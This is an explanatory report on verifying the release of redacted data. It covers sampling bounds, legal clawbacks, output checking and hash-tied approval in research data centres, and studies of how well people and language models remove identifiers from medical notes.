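Suppose a team plans to release a million documents after software has removed the names. A checker reads 2,400 of them, drawn at random, and finds no surviving names. Let *p* be the share of all the documents that still contain a name. Each randomly drawn document has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean, so the chance that all 2,400 are clean is (1 − *p*)^2,400. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.125%, and smaller if *p* is higher. Statisticians call 0.125% the 95% upper bound on *p*. When a sample contains no surviving names, dividing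 three by the number of documents checked gives approximately this bound.

With an upper bound of 0.125%, the sample cannot rule out 1,250 bad documents in a million, though the true number could be zero. For a release the size of the ChatGPT sample, the same check could not rule out 25,000.

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every bad document she sees. If she misses half of them, the bound doubles, because a bad document can go unnoticed even when it is in the sample. In general, the bound is three divided by the product of the number of documents checked and the share of bad documents she recognises when she sees them.

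| Share of bad documents the checker catches | 95% upper bound after 2,400 documents with no error found | Bad documents allowed in 1 million | Bad documents allowed in 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.125% | 1,250 | 25,000 |
| Half | 0.25% | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| One in ten | 1.25% | 12,500 | 250,000 |

The bottom row may be realistic for some kinds of error. A checker can easily spot a leftover phone number, but would need to know that the small island has only one veterinary practice to notice that the vet can be identified. In the AOL case, the reporters worked from a series of searches by the same woman, each of which might have looked harmless alone.

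If two checkers each catch half of the bad documents independently, together they catch three quarters, and the bound falls from 0.25% to about 0.17%. If both overlook the same documents, the bound stays at 0.25%. The team can estimate what share of errors its checkers miss by planting some documents with known errors among the 2,400 and counting how many the checkers find.

The sample must also be random and come from the full set of documents to be disclosed. Turiano's mistake would invalidate the calculation, because a random sample of the thousand emails in her view would have given no information about the others, however carefully she checked it.

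Even a random sample provides little information about small groups within the release. The software might handle English names well but fail on Vietnamese ones. If 1% of the 20 million conversations were in Vietnamese, a sample of 2,400 would contain about 24 of them. If all 24 were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for Vietnamese conversations would be about 12%, or roughly 23,500 conversations, each possibly from a different person. The team would have to sample Vietnamese conversations separately to learn more.

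Sampling is weakest against errors that are rare but severe. If ten of the 20 million conversations would put someone in physical danger, a perfect checker would have to read about 5.2 million at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A targeted search, such as one for words that suggest an informant or a women's refuge, would be a better use of time, though it would miss dangers its designers didn't anticipate.

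The same method can test for wrongful withholding if the team samples the documents it has set aside. Suppose software finds 5,000 relevant documents and discards a million others, and a careful check of 2,400 discarded ones finds nothing relevant. The discarded pile could still contain up to 1,250 relevant documents, so recall could be as low as 5,000 out of 6,250, or 80%.

### Why a clawback protects privilege better than privacy

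US law lets a party take back some documents that its reviewers release by mistake. Legal privilege normally allows a client to keep confidential legal advice from the other side, but handing over a privileged document can waive that right. Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents that waiver if the release was a mistake, the party had taken reasonable steps to avoid it, and the party acted promptly to correct it. The parties may then argue whether the review was careful enough.

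An order under Rule 502(d) can avoid that argument. A federal court may order that producing a document in the case does not waive privilege there or in any other federal or state proceeding. The order can apply no matter how carefully the party reviewed the documents. Lawyers often call it a clawback order because it usually comes with a procedure for returning the document. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B), once the sender claims privilege, the recipient must promptly return, set aside or destroy the document, and cannot use it until the court settles the claim.

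This works reasonably well for privilege because privilege is largely a right to keep a document out of the case. The opposing lawyer may remember a damaging email, but a judge can stop her from using it as evidence. No ruling can make a stranger forget a Social Security number or a cancer diagnosis, though, and he can misuse it outside court. Rule 502 also covers only attorney–client privilege and work product, the material lawyers prepare for a case. The parties can add a clawback for personal data to a protective order or a private agreement, which makes it easier to get the copies back but doesn't undo the disclosure.

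Wells Fargo had no clawback agreement. Sinderbrand's lawyers argued that the professional rules required them only to notify the sender promptly, not to stop reading or return the CD. By the time the courts stepped in, the contents of the CD had spread to thumb drives, paper copies and several computers. Sinderbrand and his New York lawyer hired security consultants to confirm that they had deleted everything. The consultants could examine the devices, but they could not check what people had already read or told others. The New York Times had published its story about the data five days before the restraining orders.

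A clawback agreement would have let the bank demand the CD back on 20 July without going to court, but Turiano had sent it two weeks earlier. The appeals court in the wiretap case that OpenAI cited made a similar point about protective orders, saying that limiting what recipients could do with the conversations "would not stop the initial disclosure".

A Rule 502(d) order lets a party review its documents faster and more cheaply, because disclosing a privileged document by mistake no longer waives the privilege. The people named in the documents share the risk of a lighter review but not the savings. They are also poorly placed to ask for anything back. A bank can search its production for letters from its own lawyers, while a ChatGPT user has no easy way to find out whether her conversation is among the 20 million.

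## Secure research data centres: approving the exact output

The experts in the ChatGPT case can read the conversations, subject to a court order on what they do with them. Health researchers in the UK, by contrast, often analyse patient records inside a closed computer system, known as a trusted research environment, and the records stay there. Only results such as tables, charts and statistical models may leave, and only after someone has examined them, a step known as output checking. The results aren't supposed to contain personal data, so the checker has to judge whether a reader could identify a patient from them.

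One such system is OpenSAFELY, which the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs for research on NHS patient records. A researcher writes code, OpenSAFELY runs it on a secure server, and she sees the results but not the records. Two people then check whatever she wants to take out. OpenSAFELY's documented process involves no AI, but it separates preparing a release from approving it more strictly than the police or the bank did.

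### Checking one small table

In an invented study, a researcher has analysed 100 patients in one region who have the same rare lung disease. She wants to release this table:

| Age | Patients | Nights in hospital last year |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4 | 36 |
| 40–59 | 12 | 400 |
| 60–79 | 46 | 690 |
| 80 and over | 38 | 724 |
| Total | 100 | 1,850 |

The first row describes only four people, which makes them easier to identify. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove any statistic that describes seven or fewer patients. If the researcher only deleted the row, a reader could subtract the other three rows from the total and recover the count of four. The researcher must also recalculate the totals, or merge the row with its neighbour instead.

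The minimum count differs between centres. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, the rulebook of another UK research environment, bars any count below ten, including zero, whereas OpenSAFELY generally allows zeros. OpenSAFELY used to remove counts only up to five, but researchers also rounded their counts to the nearest five, so a published "5" had to be a six or a seven. The minimum is now eight, so the smallest nonzero figure published is 10, which could stand for any count from eight to twelve.

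The second row has enough patients, but one of them spent 310 nights in hospital and another spent 60, which leaves 30 for the other ten. The patient with 60 nights can subtract her own stay from the published 400 and conclude that nobody else spent more than 340. If she met the other long-stay patient on the ward, she can estimate his stay to within 10%.

Dominance rules are meant to catch this. Under the NK rule, a cell fails if its *N* largest contributors make up *K*% or more of the total. With *N* at two and *K* at 90, the row fails because two patients account for 92.5% of the nights. Under the p% rule, a cell fails if the contributions left after removing the largest few add up to less than *p*% of the largest. With *p* at 10, the row fails again because the remainder would have to reach 31 nights, and the ten patients outside the top two have only 30 in total. Merging the first two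 rows solves both problems, because the new row has 16 patients and the top two account for 85% of its nights.

Suppose the researcher does this and releases the table. A month later, a colleague releases the same table for patients who do not have HIV. His 60–79 row shows 45 patients and 660 nights, compared with 46 and 690 in hers. No patient dominates either row, and both pass the tests above. But subtracting one row from the other shows that one patient aged 60 to 79 has HIV and spent 30 nights in hospital. Anyone who knows a woman of that age with both conditions can now work out how long she was there.

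There is no complete defence against disclosure by subtraction. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for people who work with confidential data, illustrates this with two tables, one of everyone in a sample of 150 and one of the people without diabetes. Subtracting the second from the first isolates one diabetic person aged 65 or over in the higher of two social groups. The slides offer "no theoretical solution", only the ad hoc measure of higher limits. Higher limits leave fewer small cells to subtract, but they would not have stopped the release of 46 and 45.

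OpenSAFELY asks researchers to round their counts as well. Its *Updated disclosure control guidance* explains that checkers cannot consider every other release that someone might combine with the one they are checking. Rounding to the nearest five turns both 46 and 45 into 45. A reader could still see the nights fall by 30, but could not tell whether one patient accounted for them or as many as four. OpenSAFELY also warns that researchers who make a small change to a study after its release may have to wait until enough patients have joined or left the population before running it again.

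This kind of error is hard for any approver to catch because it is not in the file. A checker could read every cell of the colleague's table and find nothing wrong unless she knew about the earlier table.

### ACRO and SACRO: software that proposes a verdict

Much of this checking is arithmetic, which a program can do while the researcher works. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, describe a free program for this called ACRO. The researcher types her usual command for making a table, with "acro" in front. ACRO builds the table, tests every cell and marks the whole output as a pass, a fail or in need of review. Its default settings require ten people per cell and apply both dominance rules at the levels in the example above, though each centre can choose its own. ACRO uses fixed rules rather than a trained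 model, so it is not AI in the usual sense, but it proposes a verdict for a person to accept or reject, as an AI tool would.

In the lung disease table, ACRO would fail the first row for its count and the second for dominance. The researcher could then redesign the table, have ACRO blank out the failing cells, or request an exception to keep the table as it is. Exceptions exist because whether a result is safe to release can depend on context. A zero may reveal that nobody in a district earns above a certain sum, or it may only confirm that people born without an organ do not get cancer of that organ. ACRO records the researcher's reason for the request, which in the demonstration by Preen and colleagues is "Trust me, I'm a professor!", but it cannot check whether the reason is valid.

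A human checker approves or rejects each output in a second program, the SACRO Viewer, and can overrule ACRO either way. The viewer shows each output with the researcher's comments, ACRO's recommendation and the failing cells in red. It also displays files that ACRO cannot analyse, without any automatic assessment. It then packages only the approved outputs for release.

Preen and colleagues stress that a "pass" means an output has met the minimum checks that staff would otherwise have done by hand, and does not certify it as safe. ACRO would pass both tables in the HIV example because it does not compare one output with another. It tests each output as the researcher creates it, and to detect disclosure by subtraction it would have to find all the other outputs that a reader might compare with it. The developers are working on at least flagging this risk within a single session. Until then,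 the checker has to look for it without ACRO's help, in tables where ACRO has marked nothing in red.

The main argument for the tool is cost. According to *SACRO*, a project description by DARE UK, the research programme that funded the work, two expert staff typically check each output, which is expensive and can delay researchers. Preen and colleagues name several organisations deploying the software, including Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales, and report that automated tests cover more than 99% of the main program's code. Neither fact shows whether checkers who use SACRO let fewer unsafe tables through, and Preen and colleagues do not measure this. In June 2026, DARE UK was still inviting centres to try the software and surveying researchers about it.

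AI has mostly featured in output checking as one of the outputs to be checked. Researchers increasingly want to take trained models out of secure data centres, but a model can retain details of the records it learned from. DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* describes tools for assessing that risk. According to its *Policies for researchers*, OpenSAFELY may refuse to release a model that predicts patients' risks if the file is too large for its checkers to assess effectively.

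At least one company also sells AI that does the checking. Lifebit's *What is Airlock and how Secure Data Export Works* advertises "AI-Powered Export Checks" and rules for approving some exports automatically. Exports approved automatically have no human sign-off. Lifebit argues that manual checking leads to "rubber-stamping under pressure" and that its software stops any output that breaks the rules. The worry about rubber-stamping is reasonable, but software can stop only what its rules or models detect, and these are a seller's claims rather than test results.

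### OpenSAFELY: two checkers who vote separately

OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy*, last updated in October 2025, requires two trained checkers to review every output independently. Airlock, a web application, enforces this. According to *About Airlock*, the application controls the number of reviews, keeps them independent and prevents researchers who are also checkers from reviewing their own requests.

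The researcher selects the files she wants to release and explains what each group of files shows, why she needs it and how she has protected it. She can also attach supporting files, such as the numbers behind a chart, which the checkers see but Airlock does not release. The two checkers open each file and either approve it or request changes. OpenSAFELY's *Review a request* shows that they learn the combined result only after both submit their reviews. If they disagree, they discuss the file and agree on a decision. A checker can request changes to a whole group of files at once but has to approve files one at a time, so approving a group takes more clicks than requesting changes to it.

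This arrangement goes well beyond NIST's rule on separating duties, which does not specify what the second person must look at. It also differs from common practice elsewhere. *Operations in Output checking*, a guide for people who run such services, summarises guidelines that recommend "four-eyes sequential checking", in which one person checks after the other. At Genomics England, which holds genetic data, a small team decides some requests alone and refers others to a six-member committee. At least two of the six must approve, according to Genomics England's *How we process your application to import and export data*. Voting separately removes one obvious way for a second checker to copy the first, but both still read the same explanation from the researcher and may share blind spots.

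Checkers need skill as well as independence. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) describes a course followed by an assessment, which candidates must pass before they check anything for OpenSAFELY. In the assessment, they review a set of requests and answer an essay question. Checkers, like the researchers, do not see the patient records, so they cannot count the patients in a table row themselves, but they can look at the underlying totals and the researcher's code.

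OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts, about 25% to too little explanation and about 20% to badly handled low counts. Checkers often find that a researcher has described a method for removing low counts but has not applied it properly in the file, an error that an approver who read only the description would miss.

Most reviews are quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files per request. Of the 75 reviews that checkers timed in the last three months of that period, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than thirty. That suggests about two minutes per file for a typical request, which may be plenty for a small table of rounded counts but leaves little time to search for earlier releases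 that someone could subtract from the new one.

These figures describe the workload and the errors that checkers caught. They do not include how often the two checkers disagreed or how many unsafe outputs got past both. Because Airlock collects two separate votes on each file, OpenSAFELY could estimate how many got past both. Suppose one checker flags 20 unsafe files in a year, the other flags 25, and 15 of these files are flagged by both. The second checker has caught 15 of the first checker's 20, or 75%. If the two err independently, the 25 files she flagged are about 75% of all the unsafe ones, so there were about 33. Together they flagged 30, so about three got past both. If they tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher.

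### Whether the released file is the checked file

A researcher could receive approval for one table and, by accident or on purpose, release another. OpenSAFELY prevents this by copying each file when the researcher adds it to a request in Airlock, according to its *Creating a release request*. If she runs her code again and the table changes, the copy stays the same. Once she has submitted the request, she cannot add, withdraw or update files unless the checkers return it to her. If she then replaces a file, Airlock cancels the reviews of that file, according to *Workflow and permissions*. Only a checker can trigger the release.

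In effect, this is exact-file approval. The guides to creating, reviewing and releasing a request do not mention hashes or checksum comparisons, though the software may compute a hash anyway. The documented protection depends on Airlock keeping the frozen copy unchanged, which is enough to stop a researcher from swapping files. Detecting a change to the stored copy by an administrator or a fault would require a further check, such as comparing the file with a hash recorded at approval.

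When the researcher finishes, ACRO writes her outputs to a folder, along with a subfolder of checksums made with SHA-256, a standard hashing method. Preen and colleagues do not describe the viewer recomputing these checksums before it packs the files for release. Checksums offer no protection unless they are compared with the files. Even then, a person who can edit the outputs folder may be able to replace both the table and its checksum, so the centre would need to keep its own copy of the checksums where the researcher cannot change them.

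### Tying an approval to a hash

An organisation could use exact-file approval for a table, a redacted PDF or a bundle of emails. The approval record would hold the file's hash, the reviewer's identity, the time, the recipient and the purpose. Comparing hashes at release detects even a tiny edit. In Archives New Zealand's *Checksums overview* (2023), changing one letter of a document changes the start of its checksum from "f75d91" to "7aca5e".

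Suppose a checker approves the merged lung disease table at 10:40, for collaborators at a hospital who are helping to write a paper. At lunchtime, one of them asks how long the longest stay was. The researcher adds a column with the longest stay in each age group, saves the file under the same name and presses send at 15:10. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| | At approval, 10:40 | At release, 15:10 |
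|---|---|---|
| File name | lung_stays.csv | lung_stays.csv |
| Columns | Age, patients, nights | Age, patients, nights, longest stay |
| Hash | 4be1…9d07 | c25a…71f3 |
| Recipient | Hospital collaborators | Hospital collaborators |
| Purpose | Draft paper | Draft paper |

The new column would reveal that one patient under 60 spent 310 nights in hospital. OpenSAFELY generally tells researchers to remove maximum values because they often describe just one or two people, and ACRO prohibits them in tables. The release system blocks the file only because the hashes differ, then returns it to the checker, who can see the new column and reject it.

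The system would also have refused the file if the researcher had only corrected a spelling mistake. Frequent refusals over trivial changes could lead checkers to approve the second version without looking at it. Airlock limits the extra work by cancelling reviews only for the file that changed, so correcting one chart does not send the other twelve files in a request back for approval. A system could also show the checker what has changed, as long as she can still open the whole file.

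The hash must come from the same copy that the checker opened. If the system hashes a different copy, she may read a safe table and approve an unsafe one. The file must also be in its final form, since adding a cover page or converting it to another format changes the hash. A zip archive has a different hash from the files inside it, so the system must compare either the individual files or the finished archive. Someone who can rewrite the approval record can make any file match. Storing the record where neither the researcher nor the sender can edit it reduces this risk.

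Software can also compare the address on an outgoing message with the recipient in the record, but it cannot check what the recipient does with the file. Genomics England's *Airlock tool* limits each approval to the uses that the researcher described in her application. The record will not stop her from using the file for something else, but it will help to show that she broke the rules.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since approval, not that the reviewer read it. A system could log how long the file was open, but she might have been away from her desk. A match also does not rule out content that her screen did not show, like the Northern Ireland police's forgotten worksheet. Restricting file formats can reduce this risk, and about 10% of OpenSAFELY's rejections are for unsupported file types.

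The reviewer may also read everything and still misjudge it. In the HIV example, both tables would pass the hash check. Even if she judges the file correctly, the recipient named in the record may have no right to it. OpenSAFELY treats this as a separate decision. According to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025), the checkers release files to a website where the project's collaborators can view them, but publishing them also requires approval from NHS England.

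### The EU rule on payments

EU law already ties a bank customer's approval of an online payment to the amount and payee she approved. The bank must usually confirm her identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which does not involve AI, adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The customer must be made aware of the amount and payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and the code the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee. Barclaycard's *Dynamic linking* gives the example of a fraudster who intercepts a £100 payment, changes it to £1,000 and redirects it to someone else. The customer's code would not be valid for the altered payment.

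The code ties an approval to one payment, as the hash and the recipient field tie it to one file and one recipient. The regulation also requires that the customer know what she is approving. This is much easier with a payment, because the amount and the payee fit on a phone screen and she usually knows whom she owes and how much. A checker cannot tell from a hash what is in a table, and no two-line summary would have warned her about the 310 nights. Even a short display helps only if it is accurate. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, several people approved a transaction that differed from the one their screens appeared to show.

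Batch payments are closer to a release of many records. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees, and someone asked the European Banking Authority, which answers queries about the rules, how this could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. Read literally, the batch rule would not detect a swap in which a payee due £100 received £900 and a payee due £900 received £100, because the total and the payees would be unchanged. A hash of the whole file would detect the swap, but an approval record that listed only the number of patients and the recipient would have the same weakness as the batch rule.

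## Experiments on removing names from medical notes

A hash can show that the file a checker approved is the file that was sent, but not how many names she missed. Medical researchers have measured how many identifying details people miss, because they often want to share doctors' and nurses' notes and must remove those details first. To test a removal method, they make an answer key, a set of notes in which several people have marked every identifier they can find. A reader's recall is the share of the identifiers in the key that she marked, and her precision is the share of her marks that are correct. A reader with low recall leaves patients exposed, and one with low precision blacks out text that the recipient should have had.

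Most of these studies start from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. One of its standards requires an organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates, phone numbers, places smaller than a state, and any other detail unique to a person.

### What people find unaided

Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, made an answer key from 2,434 nursing notes written in US intensive care units. Three clinicians independently marked the identifiers in each note, a program searched for identifiers they had missed, and another clinician settled the disagreements. The key contained 1,779 identifiers, 211 of which the team had added to make the notes harder to de-identify. In the table below, a group of readers counts as having found an identifier if any one of them marked it.

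| Readers | Lowest recall | Average recall | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Two | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Three | 98% | 98% | 99% |

A single clinician therefore missed about 19% of identifiers on average, and the weakest missed more than one in three. Adding a second reader helped a great deal, cutting the misses to about 6%. If the two readers had made their mistakes independently, they would both have missed only 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, by the same calculation as for the charity's officer and manager. The second reader caught about two thirds of the identifiers the first had missed (1 − 6%/19% ≈ 68%), whereas independence predicts about four fifths.

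This calculation is an illustration rather than a proper test, because it multiplies averages and the readers varied widely. But that variation doesn't explain the gap, because pairing readers of unequal skill should have brought the figure below 3.6%, not above it. For example, a reader who misses 6% and one who misses 32% also average 19%, but if their mistakes were independent, the share missed by both would be only 1.9%.

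A likelier explanation is that some identifiers are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half are easy and half are hard, and each reader misses 3% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each reader then misses 19% overall, and both miss the same identifiers about 6% of the time, even if they never see each other's marks.

The true overlap may be larger, because the key came from the same clinicians and a program. If all of them overlooked a nickname, it is missing from the key and does not lower anyone's measured recall.

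Adding more readers brought diminishing returns in a later experiment. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (South, Mowery and colleagues, 2014), seven people marked the same 350 medical documents. One reader had a recall of 66%, and all seven together reached 92%. If each reader had missed 34% independently, the seven together would have missed about 0.05% instead of 8%. The comparison is rough, because the readers were still in training and also had to mark things that are not identifiers, such as diseases named after people. If several readers misunderstood the instructions in the same way, that would count as a miss for all of them. Combining everyone's marks also combined their false alarms, so precision fell from 82% with one reader to 61% with seven.

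Reading is also slow. Neamatullah and colleagues report that clinicians in the group's earlier work read about 18,000 words an hour, marking about 90 identifiers. At that pace, one person working full time would need nearly seven years to read the group's full collection of about 220 million words. The team removed the identifiers with a program that used word lists and patterns. On the notes the team had used to develop it, the program's recall was 96.7%, better than any single clinician's. Without its lists of local names and places, its recall for locations fell from 97% to 37%, partly because staff often referred to hospitals by their initials.

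### When software marks the text first

Most organisations now have reason to combine software with human review. In pre-marking, software highlights likely personal details before a person reads the document. The reviewer then accepts or corrects the marks and adds any that are missing. The US Justice Department used a form of pre-marking for names in the Epstein files. Pre-marking might save time and help the reviewer notice names she would have missed, but she might also stop checking the unmarked text.

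South and colleagues tested pre-marking on a further 1,535 documents. These came from a public website for training medical transcriptionists, and the real names and dates had been changed or removed. Each of the seven readers marked 525 documents in batches of 35. The team randomly assigned seven of each reader's batches to have software help and left eight without it. In the batches with help, a program called BoB pre-marked the documents, and a second tool offered to mark repeats of whatever the reader had just marked. Readers used the second tool for only 3.6% of their marks, so the pre-marks probably account for most of the difference between batches with and without help.

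BoB performed badly, finding only 20% of what the readers were supposed to mark. About 67% of its marks were wrong, so readers had to deal with about two false alarms for every correct mark. BoB had found 92% of identifiers in the records of US military veterans, on which its developers had trained it. South and colleagues used it without retraining, as they expected most organisations would.

The pre-marks saved no time. Readers took an average of 13.6 seconds per mark with them and 13.7 seconds without. Recall was 80% with pre-marks and 82% without, and precision was 81% with pre-marks and 91% without. When the team also counted marks that only partly overlapped the right words, recall was 84% either way. A score combining recall and precision fell by a small but statistically significant amount with pre-marks.

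The main harm was that readers ended up with more wrong marks, even though they deleted most of the software's mistakes. In a real disclosure, some of these marks would black out harmless text. The extra marks fit automation bias, but the experiment cannot distinguish readers who trusted the marks from readers who grew tired of deleting them.

Other teams had better results. Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, had two people mark 2,100 Australian pathology reports, using a different method for each group of 700. In one group, the second person reviewed the first person's marks, and the work took 37.4 hours. In another, both marked the reports separately and then resolved their differences, which took 55.2 hours. In the last group, both started from reports pre-marked by a version of Neamatullah's program that the team had adapted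 to Australian details, and the work took 27.75 hours. Pre-marking therefore took 26% less time than reviewing a colleague's marks and 50% less than separate marking. The team did not count the time it spent adapting the program.

Jonnagaddala and colleagues are less clear about quality. In their summary they call pre-marking unreliable compared with reviewing a colleague's marks, but in their discussion they say there was not much difference. The readers' average agreement with the final key was 97.8% when one reviewed the other's marks, 96.6% with separate marking and 97.1% with pre-marking. The program had missed about 15% to 18% of what the readers eventually marked, so they did not simply accept its output. But the same two people produced the final key for each group after settling their differences. If the program missed a patient's name and both readers relied on it, the key would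 omit that name too, and their agreement with the key would still look high.

The most favourable evidence comes from a different task. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, had people mark diagnoses and symptoms in 1,400 announcements of clinical trials. Pre-marking from a dictionary cut the time per item by 13.85% to 21.5%, with no significant effect on accuracy or on agreement between the people marking. Their earlier paper, *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (2012), reported time savings of 2.89% to 29.1% on 900 announcements and 1,655 clinical notes, and concluded that dictionary-based pre-marking did not introduce bias. But *SemClinBr* (2022), on a collection of Portuguese clinical notes marked for medical terms, traced some inconsistencies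 to software suggestions that had spread them through the collection.

The quality of the pre-marks probably explains much of the disagreement. Readers save time when they can accept correct marks at a glance, but lose it when they have to delete wrong ones. South's readers saw mostly wrong marks from a program unsuited to their documents, whereas the Australian team had adjusted its program first. The Australian reports also contained about 18 identifiers each, against four in South's documents, so a good program could save more work. Lingren's dictionary could list symptom names in advance, which is impossible for all the nicknames that nurses use for a patient's daughter. The teams also measured time differently, with South and colleagues timing the gaps between marks within a document and Jonnagaddala and colleagues counting total hours.

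These readers were all making research datasets, not approving releases. They had training, written instructions and colleagues who would compare their marks, but no requester waiting for a reply and no manager pressing them to clear a backlog of emails. A records officer under that pressure might rely on the highlights more, and people may also try less hard when they know someone else has checked. The experiments cannot show how large either effect would be.

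These experiments also provide little evidence about software that is nearly always right. South and colleagues warned that readers might trust very precise marks too much, but BoB's marks were too imprecise to test this, because a reader who deletes two out of three marks is constantly reminded that the program makes mistakes.

### How much language models find

The older programs relied on word lists, fixed patterns or models trained on hand-labeled text. Large language models can instead follow written instructions, and they have had much higher recall in recent tests.

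Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which three trained people had marked 5,322 identifiers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 best balanced finding identifiers with avoiding wrong redactions. It found 96.0% of the identifiers, and about 88% of its redactions were correct. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% but redacted 2,264 items that the three people had not marked, compared with 679 for Sonnet. Two programs built for de-identification found 76% and 80%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weaker program, because it normally receives a list of each patient's real details, which the team withheld. The language models' lead was smaller on another 49 notes from the same hospital.

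The model's recall was 96%, but the notes averaged 53 identifiers each, so it still missed 211 in 100 notes, or about two per note. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers and raised the overall figure. Recall for names alone was about 93%.

Recognizing many of the missed identifiers required local knowledge. The models often left in abbreviations such as "TCH", for Texas Children's Hospital, and building names and pager numbers, which can help to identify a child with a rare cancer. When Palacios and colleagues added these categories to the instructions, Sonnet missed 13 such identifiers instead of 61. Its recall for names rose to about 97%, but its precision fell from 88% to 81%. Adding a list of what not to redact recovered part of the lost precision.

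Recall differs again when researchers count whole notes. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (2025), researchers trained Mistral 7B, a model small enough for many hospitals to run themselves, and tested it on 3,000 emergency department notes. Its recall by note was 93.3% for all identifiers and 99.2% for names. Only four notes still contained a name, and one of those names was a patient's.

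A second automatic check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) combined a language model running on the researchers' own computer with an older kind of model trained on clinical text. Redacting whatever either model found worked better than using either alone, because they missed different things. Palacios and colleagues tested a setup closer to separation of duties, in which one language model removed identifiers and another audited the result. This and other multi-step setups scored about the same as one model with good instructions.

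Running the same program twice can still remove more identifiers. In *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records* (2025), a program that was not a large language model left 147 of 12,472 identifiers after one pass and 41 after a second. The second pass caught 72% of those the first had missed, perhaps because removing the other identifiers had changed the surrounding text.

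When a language model removes the names, the reviewer also has to check that the rest of the note is unchanged. A program that draws boxes over names leaves the other words alone, but a model that writes out a clean copy can change them. According to *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of this research, faulty de-identification may alter clinically relevant facts, and researchers evaluate the models inconsistently. A reviewer who only looks for leftover names would not notice that the copy had dropped a sentence about an allergy, so she would have to compare it with the original.

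As with the island vet, removing every identifier on a list would not guarantee anonymity. Neamatullah and colleagues give the example of a note saying that a tornado blew away the patient's trailer the night before Christmas, a detail that a news search might match to a person. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (2025) notes that it measured which words the models redacted, not the remaining risk that someone could identify a patient.

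### Reviewing what a good model leaves

If a hospital wants to release 20,000 notes containing 100,000 identifiers, a model that finds 95% of the identifiers misses 5,000. A reviewer who finds 80% of those leaves 1,000 exposed, and one who finds 20% leaves 4,000. The two reviewers have the same job title and give the same signature, but one release exposes four times as many identifiers. The table shows how these numbers change as the model improves.

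| Share the model finds | Identifiers it leaves | Notes per leftover identifier | Exposed if the reviewer finds 80% | Exposed if the reviewer finds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 800 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 |

The 99% model with the weak reviewer exposes fewer identifiers than the 95% model with the strong one. If the hospital had to choose between improving the model this much and finding a more careful reviewer, it should improve the model.

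But the reviewer's job also becomes harder. With the 99.9% model, she would read about 200 notes for each leftover identifier. If she approved every note without opening it, she would be right about 199 times in 200 and would see no sign in her daily work that she was doing badly. The remaining identifiers are also likely to be harder to spot than average, since the model has already removed the easy ones. A reader who finds 80% of all the identifiers in an untouched note may find far fewer of the ones a good model missed.

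*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (2024) tested software on 5,042 UK reports of suspected side effects from medicines. Of about 263,000 words and word fragments, only 179 belonged to names. The software found 87% of these and missed about 23, or one in every 220 reports. At the clinicians' pace of 18,000 words an hour, a reader would come to a missed one about every 40 minutes. Many would be easy to overlook because they are short. The software found only 75% of the pieces of names with three characters or fewer, compared with 94% of the longer ones.

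Measuring the reviewer gets harder for the same reason. If an expert rechecked 400 of the 20,000 notes, the 95% model would have left about 100 identifiers in them. If the reviewer had found 80 of those, the hospital could be fairly confident that her true detection rate was between 71% and 87%. The 99.9% model would have left about two. If she had found both, her true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. The hospital could plant extra identifiers to get a larger sample, but finding a planted "John Smith" would not show whether she notices "TCH".

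The expert can miss things too. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) explains that developers usually measure recall against text that people have marked. Neamatullah and colleagues had 14 reviewers search notes that an early version of their program had cleaned, with a cash reward for whoever found the most leftover identifiers. The reviewers found 27 per 100,000 words. The team estimated that the original notes had contained 474 per 100,000, which gave the program a recall of 94.3%. That figure assumes the reviewers missed nothing. If they found only half of the leftover identifiers, the program's recall was about 89%.

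By 2026, language models were finding identifiers missing from the human readers' answer key. The models that Palacios and colleagues tested had redacted 414 items that the three readers had not marked, and the scoring counted these as errors. An expert examined 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. The team then searched the ten notes with the largest disagreements for the terms the expert had confirmed and added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. The readers had therefore missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes. The figure would probably be lower in other notes, because the team picked these ten for their large disagreements. When a model finds identifiers that the readers missed, a simple score against their key cannot show whether the model or the readers are more accurate.

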